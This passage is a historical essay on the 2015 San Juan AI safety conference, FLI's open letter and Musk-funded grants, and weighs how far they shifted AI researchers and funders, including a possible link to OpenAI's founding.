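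The meeting may still have changed what happened there. Tegmark spoke at the workshop, Soares gave a presentation, and Russell addressed about 500 people at the main conference on the long-term future of AI. Tegmark also presented FLI's grants at a separate session on funding. They now had a list of famous signatures and $10 million to give away, which probably got them a better hearing than they would have had a month earlier.

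The case for crediting the San Juan conference is much stronger for the symposium "Algorithms Among Us", held in December at the NIPS machine-learning conference. Its organisers were Shanahan, who had been on the San Juan committee; Michael Osborne, who had spoken there; and Adrian Weller, who had attended and now held an FLI grant. Three people from FLI helped them. The programme also resembled the one in San Juan, with panels on near-term effects, on when general AI might arrive, and on research priorities for beneficial AI.

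The speakers included LeCun, Legg and Andrew Ng, who then worked at the Chinese company Baidu. Krakovna (2015), in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, reported that Ng, well known for saying that worrying about general AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, now compared it to overpopulation on Alpha Centauri. But he also endorsed long-term safety research, saying it wasn't his cup of tea but somebody should do it. Scott Alexander had offered no such statement from Ng in May, so this is useful support for his argument. Krakovna helped to organise the symposium and wanted people to hear that message, but she also reported the joke.

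Ng argued that even the best forecasters can't predict anything more than five years ahead, so longer predictions are useless. Shanahan replied that someone who is completely uncertain about what happens after five years can't rule out general AI in twenty. Shanahan is right, though his point doesn't make general AI in twenty years likely. Legg, a founder of DeepMind, called the subject both overblown and underemphasised. He thought the press exaggerated how soon the danger would come, while the research problems deserved more money and thought. Speaking to a machine-learning audience, he recommended work on keeping a system's goals stable, interrupting it safely and containing it, which had been MIRI's subjects a year earlier.

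AAAI printed the letter and the research document in the winter issue of *AI Magazine*, which gave researchers something to cite other than a web page. Its publication there isn't independent evidence of approval, since AAAI's president was the letter's second signatory. MIRI's researchers also wrote a series of overview papers on their technical agenda to prepare for the San Juan meeting.

FLI's next two open letters had narrower subjects. The July letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed it, including LeCun, Horvitz, Norvig and Etzioni. The other, led by Brynjolfsson, was about the digital economy and collected about 1,050 signatures, and Conn writes that the January letter inspired it. After San Juan, then, AI researchers became more willing to make public demands about near-term topics, where sceptics and worriers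 already agreed there was a problem.

### What else could explain the change

When the talks from San Juan were published, one regular on the forum LessWrong wrote in a post, *Slides online from The Future of AI*, that 2015 was "shaping up to be another extraordinary year" for AI risk going mainstream. The word "another" implies that people who followed the subject thought the change had started in 2014.

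Popular Science reported that by January 2015 FLI had been planning the meeting for at least six months, so the planning began no later than about the time Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. Horvitz had already set up the hundred-year study at Stanford, and GiveWell had been discussing AI risk informally for several years. Between February and April 2014, GiveWell staff interviewed Tom Mitchell, Russell and Dietterich to find out why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with the arguments.

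Bostrom's book is probably the strongest alternative to the letter as an explanation for the money. According to *Request for proposals for Musk FLI AI research grants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the book was part of Musk's motive for the gift. By July, Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman were readily citing it, according to MIRI. GiveWell recommended it to readers who wanted to understand the issue, but did not endorse all of its arguments. The book gave rich and curious outsiders a reason to worry. It had done less to persuade AI researchers, whose approval the subject lacked, and many of them found it implausible.

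The fame of Musk and Hawking explains much of the press coverage, which had begun months before the letter, but it explains the researchers' behaviour less well. The celebrity warnings irritated Etzioni and Selman, and an academic who feared looking like a crank had little to gain from agreeing with Musk, a car company executive, that developing AI was like summoning a demon.

Progress in deep learning is the best alternative explanation for what researchers did. Almost 4,000 people attended NIPS in 2015, nearly twice as many as the year before, and Krakovna felt there "how quickly the field of machine learning is progressing". With so many newcomers and so much money, people would have asked about AI's effects on society even without FLI. As machines improved, questions about more capable ones sounded less like science fiction. Selman had credited this progress with changing his colleagues'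 minds. But deep learning can't explain why the organisers of a NIPS symposium chose research priorities for beneficial AI as a topic, or why three people from FLI were helping them.

These causes also depended on one another. Deep learning made researchers more willing to listen, the book and the celebrities attracted funders, and the conference brought the two groups together with a list of research topics. Musk was already alarmed and might well have spent the money on AI safety without the conference, but he would have been less likely to spend it through an open competition for university researchers based on the research document.

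The clearest sign of the letter's own effect is in GiveWell's history. Its staff paused their inquiry when they heard that a conference was coming, attended it, and then studied the letter and the research document. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority. In its August overview, GiveWell wrote that mainstream computer scientists had paid the subject limited attention before the letter. It was also uncertain whether the signatories meant to support research on losing control of advanced AI.

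GiveWell's staff argued that it didn't much matter whether the signatories meant to support such research. If they did, that was "reason to take the problem more seriously". If they didn't, they had signed without engaging with the question, so the experts best placed to examine the danger weren't doing so, and outsiders should prepare for it themselves.

The argument leaves out people like Selman, who had thought about the danger, considered it small and signed because a little research seemed sensible. He neither endorsed the worry nor signed inattentively. The passage is still good evidence of the letter's influence, because the funder counted the signatures in favour of spending money despite not knowing what they meant.

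### What it cost

Some critics thought FLI had made the public conversation worse. The letter had already produced alarmed headlines, and the gift produced more. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015) was out the day after the public announcement. Even the Oxford Martin School, which housed Bostrom's institute, carried a report on the grants on its website under a similar title, *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. Sofge, at Popular Science, complained that journalists now had "another bombshell of a quote" from somebody who wasn't an AI researcher.

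Tegmark replied in the July press release, which went out the week a new Terminator film opened. He said the danger of the Terminator scenario was "that it distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". In FLI's defence, reporters had been writing such stories since at least 2009, years before the open letter. But FLI had chosen to make its largest announcement through Musk, whose remark about demons had dominated coverage the previous autumn, and it had no public-relations professional working on the grants. Open Philanthropy thought this risky, though it was pleased with how the publicity turned out. Bengio and others feared damage to investment and student recruitment, but there is little sign of it that year, when attendance at NIPS nearly doubled.

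A more serious objection is that some of the money paid for work that researchers would have done anyway. Open Philanthropy raised this objection to its own grant, and thought some of the projects would fairly likely have found other funders. André Platzer's project at Carnegie Mellon may be an example. He received $200,000 to extend a verification tool that engineers had already used to analyse an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and an ordinary science agency might well have funded that work.

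Other projects had fewer options. Losing its FLI grant would have mattered to AI Impacts, a small project run by Katja Grace that studies when advanced AI might arrive and what would follow. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that FLI's $49,310, with $8,700 from Bostrom's institute, would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

Open Philanthropy argued in its defence that most of the projects might not have found money elsewhere, and that the competition had to succeed as a whole to encourage people to enter the field. That is reasonable, but if the benefit is encouragement, a project can produce nothing new and still count as worthwhile, which makes it hard to show that the programme failed. A better test would be whether the winners of near-term grants kept working on safety after the money ran out.

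The first large grants programme for AI safety also spent rather little on deep learning, the technology that later became the main reason for worry. Open Philanthropy noticed that deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners. One exception was Fuxin Li of Georgia Tech, who received $121,642 to predict when a deep network is about to make a mistake. FLI had advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and it capped universities' overhead charges at 15 per cent. Some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew between rounds, and Open Philanthropy suspected that small budgets and long forms were part of the reason. FLI could reply that it had to choose from the proposals it received, and that in early 2015 nobody knew which methods would lead to advanced AI.

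The conference's most serious harm may have been its part in the founding of OpenAI, which Krakovna reported from NIPS in December. Ilya Sutskever led the new company, and Musk and Altman were among its backers. Musk and Sutskever had both been in San Juan, and in June Sutskever had spoken at an FLI dinner with Russell, Shanahan and Tallinn. OpenAI's aim of keeping AI "beneficial" for humanity repeated a word from the letter. Its backers had pledged $1 billion, nearly 150 times the value of the 37 grants. Someone who thinks OpenAI sped up a dangerous race could therefore argue that the San Juan conference helped to start the company.

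Krakovna, who knew both circles, doesn't connect the conference with OpenAI's founding. She was excited by the news of the founding, but worried that publishing research openly might become unwise as systems got closer to general AI. The founders said that breakthroughs would be safer in a non-profit than in companies driven by money. The letter doesn't raise this question of ownership. Musk had been warning about AI before the meeting, and Sutskever was already a leading deep learning researcher. Both of these central figures at OpenAI attended the conference eleven months before its launch, which makes some influence plausible, but it isn't evidence that they would have acted differently if they hadn't attended.
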